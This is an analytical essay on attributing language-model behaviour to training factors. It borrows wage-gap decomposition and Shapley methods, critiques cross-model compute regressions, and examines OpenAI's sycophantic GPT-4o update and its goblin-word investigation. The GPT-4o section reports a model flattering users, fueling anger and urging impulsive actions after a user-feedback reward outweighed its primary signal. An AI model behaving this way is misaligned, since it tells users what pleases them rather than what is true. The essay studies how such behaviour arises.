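Fortin and colleagues describe an alternative that Ñopo proposed in 2008. It calculates the explained and unexplained parts only for people who have counterparts, and adds two more parts for the men and the women who have none. Suppose men average 22 an hour and women 18. A fifth of the men are in senior jobs that no women have, and they average 30, while the other men average 20. All the women have counterparts. The men without counterparts then account for

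0.2 × (30 − 20) = 2.0

of the gap of 4. The remaining 2.0 is a gap between comparable workers, which the researcher can split in the usual way. This is more honest than extrapolation, but it leaves open whether the absence of women from senior jobs is itself a result of discrimination.

When researchers compare men and women on many characteristics, they have to decide who counts as comparable. They commonly drop anyone whose characteristics are too rare in the other group, but there is no agreed cutoff for "too rare", and the results can depend heavily on the choice. Flachaire and Picard avoid the cutoff by changing the reference wage. For each combination of characteristics, they average men's and women's pay, weighted by each sex's share of the people with that combination. If everyone with a certain combination is a woman, the reference is women's pay, so researchers don't have to guess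 what men would earn.

They acknowledge that their method is particularly sensitive to irrelevant characteristics. In an extreme case, a variable that identified nearly every woman but had no effect on pay would make each group its own reference, and the unexplained part of the wage gap would almost vanish.

Impossible combinations of training factors raise the same choice as people without counterparts do in wage-gap research. Assuming a flattery rate for an impossible combination is a form of extrapolation, while averaging over only the possible orders of the factors is closer to dropping the people without counterparts.

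### Reporting interactions separately

Averaging over orders gives one number per factor, but it can hide how much one factor's effect depends on another. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, gives the example of East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment rose sharply and so did the income difference between people with and without jobs. Higher unemployment would hardly have changed the distribution of income under the nearly socialist incomes of 1990, but it had an extreme effect under the incomes of a few years later. Averaging the two gives a moderate effect that describes neither situation.

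Biewen proposes reporting the effect of changing each factor alone, then the interactions of every pair, every three factors and so on. These are the dividends from the discussion of Shapley values. In the running example, they are 2, 6 and 0 points for the single factors and 12, 1, 1 and 2 for the combinations. He considers the Shapley value less informative, but not wrong.

A factor's own effect in the list also stays the same when a team merges other factors. If the reward and the length of reinforcement learning become one factor, its own effect is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 points and its interaction with the data is 12 + 1 + 2 = 15 points. The data's own effect is still 2 points, whereas the same merger changed the data's Shapley value.

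But the list grows quickly, from seven numbers for three factors to 1,023 for ten. Interactions among several factors are also hard to measure. The three-way interaction in the running example combines all eight cells, so with seed noise of 2 points and one run per cell, its standard error is 5.7 points, nearly three times its actual size. Like other ways of reporting interactions separately, Biewen's method also depends on which recipe the team starts from. A practical report might therefore give the single effects measured from each of the two recipes, along with the few interactions that clearly exceed the noise.

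### When a decomposition measures a cause

Fortin and colleagues explain what must be true for the unexplained part of a wage gap to reflect only a difference in how two groups are paid. Their clearest example is the gap between union members and other workers.

- The pay of non-members has to be a valid guide to what members would earn without their union. It would not be if abolishing the union changed everyone's pay.
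- Every combination of characteristics has to occur in both groups.
- Among workers with the same measured characteristics, unmeasured ones such as ability have to be distributed in the same way in both groups. Economists call this ignorability.

Ignorability allows educated workers to be more able than others, as long as the relationship between education and ability is the same for members and non-members. The estimated pay rate for education will then be wrong, because it includes some of the reward for ability, but the division of the gap into two parts can still be right. Estimating how much of the gap is due to education alone requires stronger assumptions.

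If all three conditions hold, the unexplained part calculated at non-members' pay rates is the average effect of membership on members' wages. Calculated at members' pay rates, it is the average effect that membership would have on non-members' wages. Choosing the pay rates, which seems arbitrary when dividing a gap, therefore means choosing which group's wages to study.

Ignorability fails if people join unions for unmeasured reasons that also affect their pay. Researchers can sometimes work around this by following the same workers over time, or by finding a factor that affects membership but doesn't directly affect wages. The second approach estimates the effect of membership only for workers whose membership that factor changes.

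Fortin and colleagues are more pessimistic about sex and race. People don't choose their group the way they choose to join a union, and many of their characteristics may be consequences of belonging to it. The decomposition can still help researchers decide what to study. If occupation accounts for much of the gap, it makes sense to study how men and women come to have different jobs.

### Retraining instead of estimating

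Economists can't observe what a woman would have earned over her career at a man's pay rates, so they have to estimate it from other people's wages. A model developer can often train the comparison model it needs. The developer also decides which runs get the new reward, so the models don't select themselves into it. If the developer uses randomly chosen seeds for every recipe, the remaining differences between runs are noise, which averaging over more runs will reduce. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the best of ten seeds for the new recipe but only a single seed for the old one.

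Whether a team can fill a missing cell therefore often depends on its budget, and filling one costs much more if the team has to repeat pretraining. Some cells can't be filled on any budget, and even a complete table doesn't determine how to divide joint effects. But for the other cells, the team can train the models and observe what they do instead of guessing.

Outsiders rarely have this option because they lack the recipes and usually the money. They have to compare whichever models developers have released, much as an economist compares whichever workers appear in a survey.

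## Regressions across released language models

The usual way to compare released models is to collect many of them, record what their developers have disclosed about training, and fit a regression that predicts test scores from those details. The coefficient on a detail such as training compute estimates how much scores differ between models that used different amounts of compute but match on the other variables in the regression.

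A regression across released models takes almost no compute, and it can include models that only their developers could afford to train. But developers chose these recipes for their own reasons, so models that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

### Compute, release date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted this equation:

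ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction, so the left side is the log of its odds of success.
- β₀ is a constant.
- c is training compute in FLOPs, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2.
- δ is the effect of the release period, which stands for progress that all developers share. There are three periods, and the first is the baseline.
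- ν is the effect of the developer, the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten major developers have their own effects, measured relative to a group of small developers.
- ε is the residual, which contains everything else about the model.

Dividing an effect by β converts it into a difference in log10 compute. The effect of the last period is 0.692, so reaching a given score with early-2023 methods would have taken 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute as with late-2024 methods.

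That estimate is imprecise, since changing β by one standard error, with the period effect fixed, moves it to about 5 or 14. The effect of the middle period is 0.702, slightly larger than that of the last period, so the regression shows no shared progress after the middle of the sample.

Developer effects on compute efficiency, measured relative to small developers, range from 2.3 times for DeepSeek to about 61 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. Models from the same developer also differ widely. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of the residuals uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics, the shared gain is 11-fold and the spread within developers is 186-fold.

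Some of this spread probably reflects real differences in fine-tuning or specialization, but errors in the compute figures add to it. If the recorded compute is ten times too high, the model looks ten times less efficient than it is. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOPs, which is what their formula gives when it counts all 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its actual compute was about 18 times lower.

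The opposite error can overstate a developer's advantage. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, which developers often generate with a larger model. In a review of progress in AI software, the research group Epoch AI points out that compute estimates usually leave out the larger model's training. Part of Microsoft's 61-fold advantage may therefore come from compute used to train another model.

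The sample also contains fewer independent training runs than models. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 of the models build on 211 base models, and a fine-tuned version generally gets its base model's token count.

### What a share of variance measures

Mertens and colleagues also divided the variance in log-odds among compute, release period and developer. Compute accounts for 32% of the variance in the full sample and 45% among the major developers. Across the four samples below, developer accounts for 14% to 34% and release period for 3% to 10%.

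| Sample | Models | Variance explained | Effect of ten times the compute, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 53% | 0.79 |
| Major developers | 122 | 64% | 0.89 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 68% | 1.10 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 61% | 0.47 |

These shares describe differences across a whole collection of models, so they don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap between two particular models. Training compute explains 32% of the variance across the collection, but it would account for none of the gap between two models trained with the same compute and all of the gap between two models that differed only in compute. The shares also depend on which models are in the sample, just as the genetic share of variation in plant height depends on which environments the plants grow in.

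The division uses Shapley values to split explained variance among groups of predictors, rather than to split joint effects. The players are the groups, and v(S) is the share of variance that a regression explains when it contains only the predictors in S. For example, if compute alone explains 40% of the variance, release period alone 25%, and the two together 45%, compute adds 40 points when it enters first and 20 when it enters second. Compute is therefore assigned the average, 30 points, and release period is assigned the remaining 15.

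The two predictors are correlated because later models tend to have more compute, so each is a partial proxy for the other. This would be true even if their effects on the score were additive.

The equation has no interaction terms, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds for every developer in every period. If a training method helps only large models, its effect ends up in the residual or distorts the other coefficients. The Shapley step cannot recover that effect because it only divides up what the regression explains.

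Mertens and colleagues tested separately for interactions between compute and release period. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute was 0.16 larger in the last period than in the first, with a standard error of 0.19. They conclude that the effect did not change by a statistically meaningful amount, but the estimate is also compatible with a large change. Over a 5,000-fold increase in compute, 0.16 per tenfold step adds up to about 0.6, nearly as much as the entire effect of shared progress. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, are a reason to take the possibility of a large change seriously.

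A single straight line may also fit poorly. In the table's coefficients for major developers, ten times the compute adds less than half as much for the larger models as for the smaller ones. This problem is common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance depends on pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases.

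### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

The same regression can also break down the gap between two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first period, with an adjusted score of 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, with 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues calculated how much each term in the regression contributed to this rise, and dividing each contribution by the unrounded total gives its share.

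| Term | Change in log-odds | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | 115% |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 27% |
| Developer | +0.3 | 11% |
| Model-specific residual | −1.3 | −53% |

According to the equation, the extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score to about 89%, higher than GPT-4.5's. The negative residual means GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its time, while Llama 2 70B did better than it predicts for a Meta model.

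Since the equation has no interactions, these contributions don't depend on the order of the changes, as long as we measure them in log-odds. But they do depend on β. If β were 0.47, the value for the larger models, the extra compute would add only 1.7, or 68% of the change.

Each factor's share of the gap between two models becomes useless when the gap is small, and its contribution in log-odds is much easier to understand. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. In log-odds, the smaller compute subtracted 1.4, shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.8. The total change was only 0.1, so compute's share would be about −1,400%.

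### Shares that depend on where zero is

In the paper's most prominent result, Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. Each figure is a share of one model's score, not of the improvement from one model to the other.

Each such share is a model's compute term divided by the sum of all its terms. The size of the compute term depends on where we start counting compute, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if we count from about 10^18 FLOPs, but other starting points give very different shares for the same two models.

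| Compute counted from | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10^18 FLOPs | 77% | 88% |
| 10^21 FLOPs | 62% | 84% |
| 10^23 FLOPs | 34% | 78% |

Compute's share of the change is 115% in every row, because the starting point cancels when we subtract one model from the other. The choice of small developers as the baseline also affects the level shares but cancels out of the change.

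The rise from 77% to 88% therefore doesn't measure how much of the progress came from compute. Yet the paper's abstract reports that compute explains 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier, a range that seems to be based on these level shares. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' group, gives the same range as a share of performance.

### An unpublished compute figure

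OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues took their figures for large proprietary models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates, and acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain. Their value for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOPs. Epoch AI's list of the largest models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 60 times less.

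The figure can also be estimated from hardware. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, training took about 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOPs. Even at full speed, 100,000 chips would perform only about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOPs in 165 days.

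The table shows how the choice affects the split, with the regression's coefficients unchanged.

| GPT-4.5's compute in FLOPs | Basis | Compute's share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's list | 59% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | hardware, low end | 68% |
| 5.7 × 10^26 | hardware, high end | 89% |
| 4 × 10^27 | Mertens and colleagues | 115% |

It is fairly safe to conclude that compute is the largest contributor, since it ranks first in every row. The claim that compute can account for the entire improvement depends on the highest estimate.

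With the lowest estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, the model-specific residual almost vanishes. This isn't good evidence for the estimate, because Epoch AI appears to have inferred it from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, using the usual relationship between compute and scores. Regressing scores on such an estimate is circular, because the residual will be small whether or not the estimate is right.

When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best model. Compute was again the largest contributor, adding 1.5 to the log-odds. The published contributions for this comparison don't add up to the change in score, so compute's share of the change is hard to determine.

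### Eight months to halve the compute

This kind of regression grew out of attempts to measure algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Their equation for the loss is

L = (A / N^α) e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) e^(−b(Y − Y₀)),

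where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. A, B, α and β are constants that describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The constants a and b describe how it falls over time for models of the same size with the same amount of data.

The growth rate of data efficiency is b/β, and that of parameter efficiency is a/α. Together they imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating that rate gives the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain.

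Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the gap between pairs of models. From an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, larger models and datasets accounted for 93% of the predicted improvement, and better algorithms for 7%. From a recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, the split was 59% to 41%. The Shapley values divide joint effects between the factors, because more data and better use of data multiply in the equation. But these joint effects come from the form of the equation, since nobody trained models with the missing combinations of scale and algorithms.

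The share attributed to algorithms can fall even if algorithmic progress doesn't slow down. In MIT CSAIL's summary of the study, Tamay Besiroglu says the team's preferred explanation is that algorithmic progress continued at a roughly constant rate while compute grew faster.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers often introduced better algorithms and larger models at the same time, which makes the effects of algorithms and scale hard to separate. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the result. The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, although some are clearly ahead. Developers also know how good their algorithms are, for example from smaller experiments, when they decide how much compute and data to use.

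Whitfill simplifies the equation to one input, data, and adds a term ε for how much better a developer's methods are than the trend for that year:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The regression leaves out ε. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, so its estimate of β is too high and its estimate of b/β, the rate of progress, is too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, the bias usually goes the other way.

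The correlation between data and methods across developers could plausibly be positive or negative. The best-funded developers may have both the best engineers and the most data, but a developer whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for more data. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

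Some evidence suggests the estimate was too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and the compute needed halves every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data.

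Mertens and colleagues include developer effects, which remove lasting differences between developers but not differences between one developer's recipes. If a developer tries several recipes at small scale and uses most of its compute on the best one, compute will look more effective than it is. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changes a developer's compute but not its methods.

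In Epoch AI's review, a co-author of the 2024 study accepts the criticism and calls it potentially devastating. The review collects published estimates of yearly compute savings, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It lists 3-fold for the 2024 study, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 based on updated data. The reviewer's own best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

The 7.5-fold gain in the 809-model study equals about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 result. This agreement is only modest support, because both studies could have the same selection bias.

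The review also questions the name "algorithmic progress", because much of the gain may come from better data, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better use of data. In the factorial experiment with seven model recipes and seven corpora, better data brought a larger gain than better model recipes, though only in small models.

### Regressions on specific design choices

Release dates and developer names are proxies for training choices that the researcher can't see. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to include those choices directly. They collected 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and no post-training. For each model, they recorded architectural details and the proportions of web text, code, books and other material in the training data.

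Many developers had not published those proportions, so the researchers estimated them by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and using another language model to sort the texts by type. Where the true share of web text was known, its correlation with the share in the generated texts was 0.92.

They then trained a tree-based regressor to predict scores on 12 benchmarks and tested it on held-out models. Adding the design choices as inputs reduced the average error by 3% to 28% compared with using only model size and the number of training tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, the error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percentage points.

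The share of code in the training data was the most useful design choice for prediction. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on several tests of language and reasoning, and 15–25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Architectural choices unrelated to size had only small effects.

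These findings rely on SHAP values, which use Shapley's rule to divide a regressor's prediction among its input features. Unlike the equation for the 809 models, decision trees can represent interactions, so here the rule also divides interactions among the features involved. But these interactions in the regressor's predictions reflect the effects of training only if the regressor has learned those effects and not just which training choices tend to occur together.

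Liu and colleagues tested two of their findings by training new 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was a good balance between language and code, as the regression had suggested. More web text generally worsened TruthfulQA results, although on one measure a model with 50% web text did slightly better than one with 30%.

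These runs use only 10 billion tokens each, but they are stronger evidence about the effect of code than the 92 released models because the researchers chose the mixtures themselves. The regression's role was to identify mixtures worth testing.

### What undisclosed recipes do to the estimates

All these studies depend on what developers publish, which is often very little. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open models or model groups against 24 criteria for describing pretraining. For most, the documentation gave the size of the training data, but only three met the criterion for its composition by subject area, and only two met the criterion for final training compute. Some of the others gave partial figures, such as GPU-hours without enough explanation.

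Newer models are not reliably better documented. The later release met fewer criteria in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases, and more in six. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on a wider range of disclosures, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies were least open about.

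When a developer doesn't disclose a factor, other terms in the regression absorb its effect. The effect becomes part of the developer effect if the developer uses the factor in all its models, and part of the residual if it uses the factor in only some. If the factor tends to accompany high compute, the regression attributes some of its effect to compute. "Secret sauce" is therefore a label for undisclosed differences, like the unexplained part of a wage gap. These differences may include better data, more synthetic text from larger models, or training on material that resembles the test.

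Uncertain compute figures cause a further bias, because random errors in a predictor usually shrink its coefficient. In the 809-model sample, the 95th percentile of compute is 1,321 times the 5th. With that spread, β would come out about a quarter too small if the figures were typically wrong by a factor of three. Correcting β would lower the shared gain from 7.5-fold to about 4.5-fold, if the period effect stayed the same. Adding more models to the sample would not remove this bias.

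Leaving out poorly documented models avoids some of these errors, but the results then describe only well-documented models. Liu and colleagues included only models with published parameter and token counts, which may differ systematically from the rest. The 809-model study left out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on the compute these models use while answering, and its data end in March 2025, so its estimates may not apply to newer models.

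The gaps in the data are even more serious for a behavior such as flattery, because the relevant factors would include reward signals and post-training data, and none of these regressions has a term for either.

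## Tracing a deployed model's behavior to changes in its training

Developers know the reward signals and post-training data that outsiders' regressions leave out, and they can retrain their own models. OpenAI has published accounts of two investigations into unwanted behavior in ChatGPT, one about flattery and the other about goblins. It found plausible causes in both cases but did not report training a model that differed from the released one only in a suspected cause.

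### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. That Sunday, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

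The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it often tests such changes separately, combines them in one model and then evaluates that model for launch.

If there had been only three changes, there would be eight possible combinations. This process would have covered five of them: the old model, the three models with one change each, and the full update. OpenAI reports nothing about the three models with two changes each, which would show the effect of reverting a single change from the full update.

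Even those five cells lacked a measure of sycophancy, because no launch evaluation tracked it. OpenAI's statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually" refers to other measures. OpenAI had never ruled out an increase in sycophancy from any of the changes.

User tests could not fill this gap. OpenAI compared versions on a small number of users by metrics such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update used as a reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on that test whether or not it flatters users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it.

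The case is therefore weaker evidence of an interaction than it first appears. The invented numbers below show three ways the update could have raised sycophancy by 15 points, and OpenAI's published evidence fits all of them.

| Explanation | Feedback alone | Memory alone | Fresher data alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change is responsible | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The effects add up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
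| Only the combination matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Restoring the old version is good evidence that something in the update caused the behavior, but it doesn't help identify which change was responsible because it reverted every change at once.

OpenAI's explanation is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That could produce an effect that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose an honest answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 8. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 5.4 to 4.8. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 5.6 to 4.8. If the primary signal started with all the weight, two changes that each cut its weight by 20 percentage points would favor the flattering answer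 only when combined. But a single cut of 40 points would have the same effect.

OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. In its April 29 statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it gave an "early assessment" that each of several changes "may have played a part". It said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. This caution is appropriate because OpenAI reports no sycophancy scores for models with only some of the changes.

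### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company noticed an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4. This time it found that 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" came from the 2.5% of responses that went to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language.

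Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78,

so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses. Part of that difference may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. Part of it comes from the prompt, which OpenAI considers a partial explanation.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned only as often as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds, to 34% (33.3/97.5) of their earlier level, without any change to the model's weights. The drop would come from a change in the mix of responses, like a change in the mix of prompts in Kitagawa's formula. OpenAI did see mentions drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes this to the retirement, but such a drop is not evidence of what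 training had taught the model.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task was sensible because some tasks call for creatures more than others. The comparison can't show whether the reward favored the words themselves or a playful style that tends to include them. This makes little difference to the spread of the words, since reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring output more likely. The 76.2% figure measures how common the preference was across datasets, and OpenAI doesn't say how large the preference was.

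The Nerdy reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, so it could not directly explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the behavior had transferred from one setting to the other. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. If mentions doubled from 78 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 per 10,000 without it, they would rise by 78 and 1 per 10,000, respectively. Some other reward or data that encouraged goblins in both settings could also have caused the parallel rise. A training run without the Nerdy reward could rule out that explanation.

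OpenAI thinks the habit then spread further through supervised fine-tuning on model-written outputs, because the reward favored playful outputs and some of those contained goblins. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

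That last rise is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on users choosing the personality. It fits the theory about reused data, but GPT-5.5 presumably differed from GPT-5.4 in other ways too. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the creature examples came from earlier models, or how often GPT-5.5 would have mentioned goblins without those examples. So the Nerdy reward very likely contributed to the increase, but its share is unknown.

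The fix won't show how much of the behavior came from the reward either. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later model that mentions goblins less would differ from the earlier ones in both respects. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI also added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

A controlled study supports the idea that such a habit can spread between prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used supervised fine-tuning to make small models mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under the others. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for changing the answers the model gave without a system prompt, the rate under other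 prompts fell to 4.5%. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison like this, in which only one part of the training changes.

How much the habit spread to other prompts varied widely. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, the goblin rate was 62 points higher under that prompt than under the others on average, so most of the habit stayed with the prompt used in training. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, where Nerdy responses also contained far more goblins than the rest, but it means that a habit trained under one prompt does not automatically spread to others.

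### Effects passed on through later stages

The goblin case involves an indirect effect of reward that the running example left out. Besides directly reinforcing some outputs, a reward can change the data that a later stage or a later model learns from. The table gives invented goblin rates, in mentions per 10,000 responses, for a new model whose fine-tuning data come from an older one.

| | Older model trained without the reward | Older model trained with the reward |
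|---|---|---|
| New model trained without the reward | 2 | 6 |
| New model trained with the reward | 10 | 30 |

Using the reward for both models adds 28 mentions. As with any interaction, the split between the reward's direct effect and its effect through the data depends on which is introduced first. If the reward is introduced first, while the data is still clean, its direct effect is 8 and the data accounts for the other 20. If the older model's creature-filled data is introduced first, the data accounts for only 4 and the reward's direct effect is 24.

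Holding the fine-tuning data fixed would measure only the direct effect, just as controlling for occupation removes part of the effect of discrimination from a wage gap. Filtering the data may also remove less of the indirect effect than it seems to. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models passed on their political and religious leanings to smaller models through training data that contained no explicit opinion questions. If a playful style can spread the same way, deleting every "goblin" from the data might not remove the tendency.

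Training stages normally run in a fixed order, but a team can still switch factors from recipe A to recipe B in any order. It can train a model with new fine-tuning data and the old reward, or with old data and the new reward. Every combination can be trained, unlike in the earlier cases, where missing prerequisites ruled out some orders. The fixed order of stages does affect how much work a comparison takes and what it means. After changing the fine-tuning data, the team has to repeat reinforcement learning, and the changed model will generate different responses to train on. "The same reinforcement learning" therefore means the same prompts, reward and settings, but not the same training examples.

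The effect of a training stage can depend considerably on the model it starts from. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a finding that models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning can end up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. A team that chose its fine-tuning data by scores measured right after fine-tuning could therefore choose the wrong data for the finished model.

Liu and colleagues studied such effects with survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree. They trained models on answers from both groups, in proportions from 0% to 100%, and measured how far the models leaned toward one group. The training methods were supervised fine-tuning; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt.

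All the sequences Liu and colleagues tried exaggerated the imbalance in the data, at least on questions the training covered. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last, and weaker still when DPO on balanced data came before it. This may be because DPO makes the model very confident, so its sampled answers are nearly identical and GRPO has little to compare. They also conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, because the reverse order gave much stronger exaggeration. That comparison is less clear because only the last stage used unbalanced data, so the two sequences also differ in which method learned from the imbalance.

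They also tried to remove a partisan leaning by training further on balanced data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought models close to neutral, whatever their initial leaning. DPO changed the leaning of these models only slightly, but it still mattered to how they behaved because it preserved what an earlier stage had taught them.

An earlier training stage can even change how far a behavior learned in a later one spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained models to flatter users under one system prompt, and flattery was 20.7 points more common under that prompt than under others. In models that had first been trained to mention goblins without a system prompt, the difference was only 7.4 points. A developer who looked only at the flattery stage would miss part of why the flattery had spread.

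### Estimating what a stage did without retraining

Repeating every later stage for each comparison is expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose estimating a stage's effect from records of the original training run, which they call accountability attribution. Their question is how the finished model's behavior would differ if the updates in that stage had not happened. In symbols, the effect is

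τ = γ(θ) − γ(θ₋S),

where θ stands for the weights of the actual model, θ₋S for the weights it would have had without stage S, and γ for the behavior, such as the log-probability of a correct answer.

The method starts with the change that each update in the stage made to the weights, which the records contain exactly. It then estimates how much of that change survived the rest of training. For a model with a single weight and the simplest optimizer, each later update multiplies the change by about

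1 − ηh,

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. Suppose an update moved the weight by 0.5, η is 0.1 and h is 1. Each later update keeps 90% of the change, so after ten of them about 0.17 is left. If h were −1, each update would instead enlarge the change by 10%, and it would grow to about 1.3. The last step multiplies the surviving change by how strongly the behavior depends on the weight in the finished model. The full method does this for all the weights together, allows for momentum and weight decay, and adds up the estimates for all the updates in the stage.

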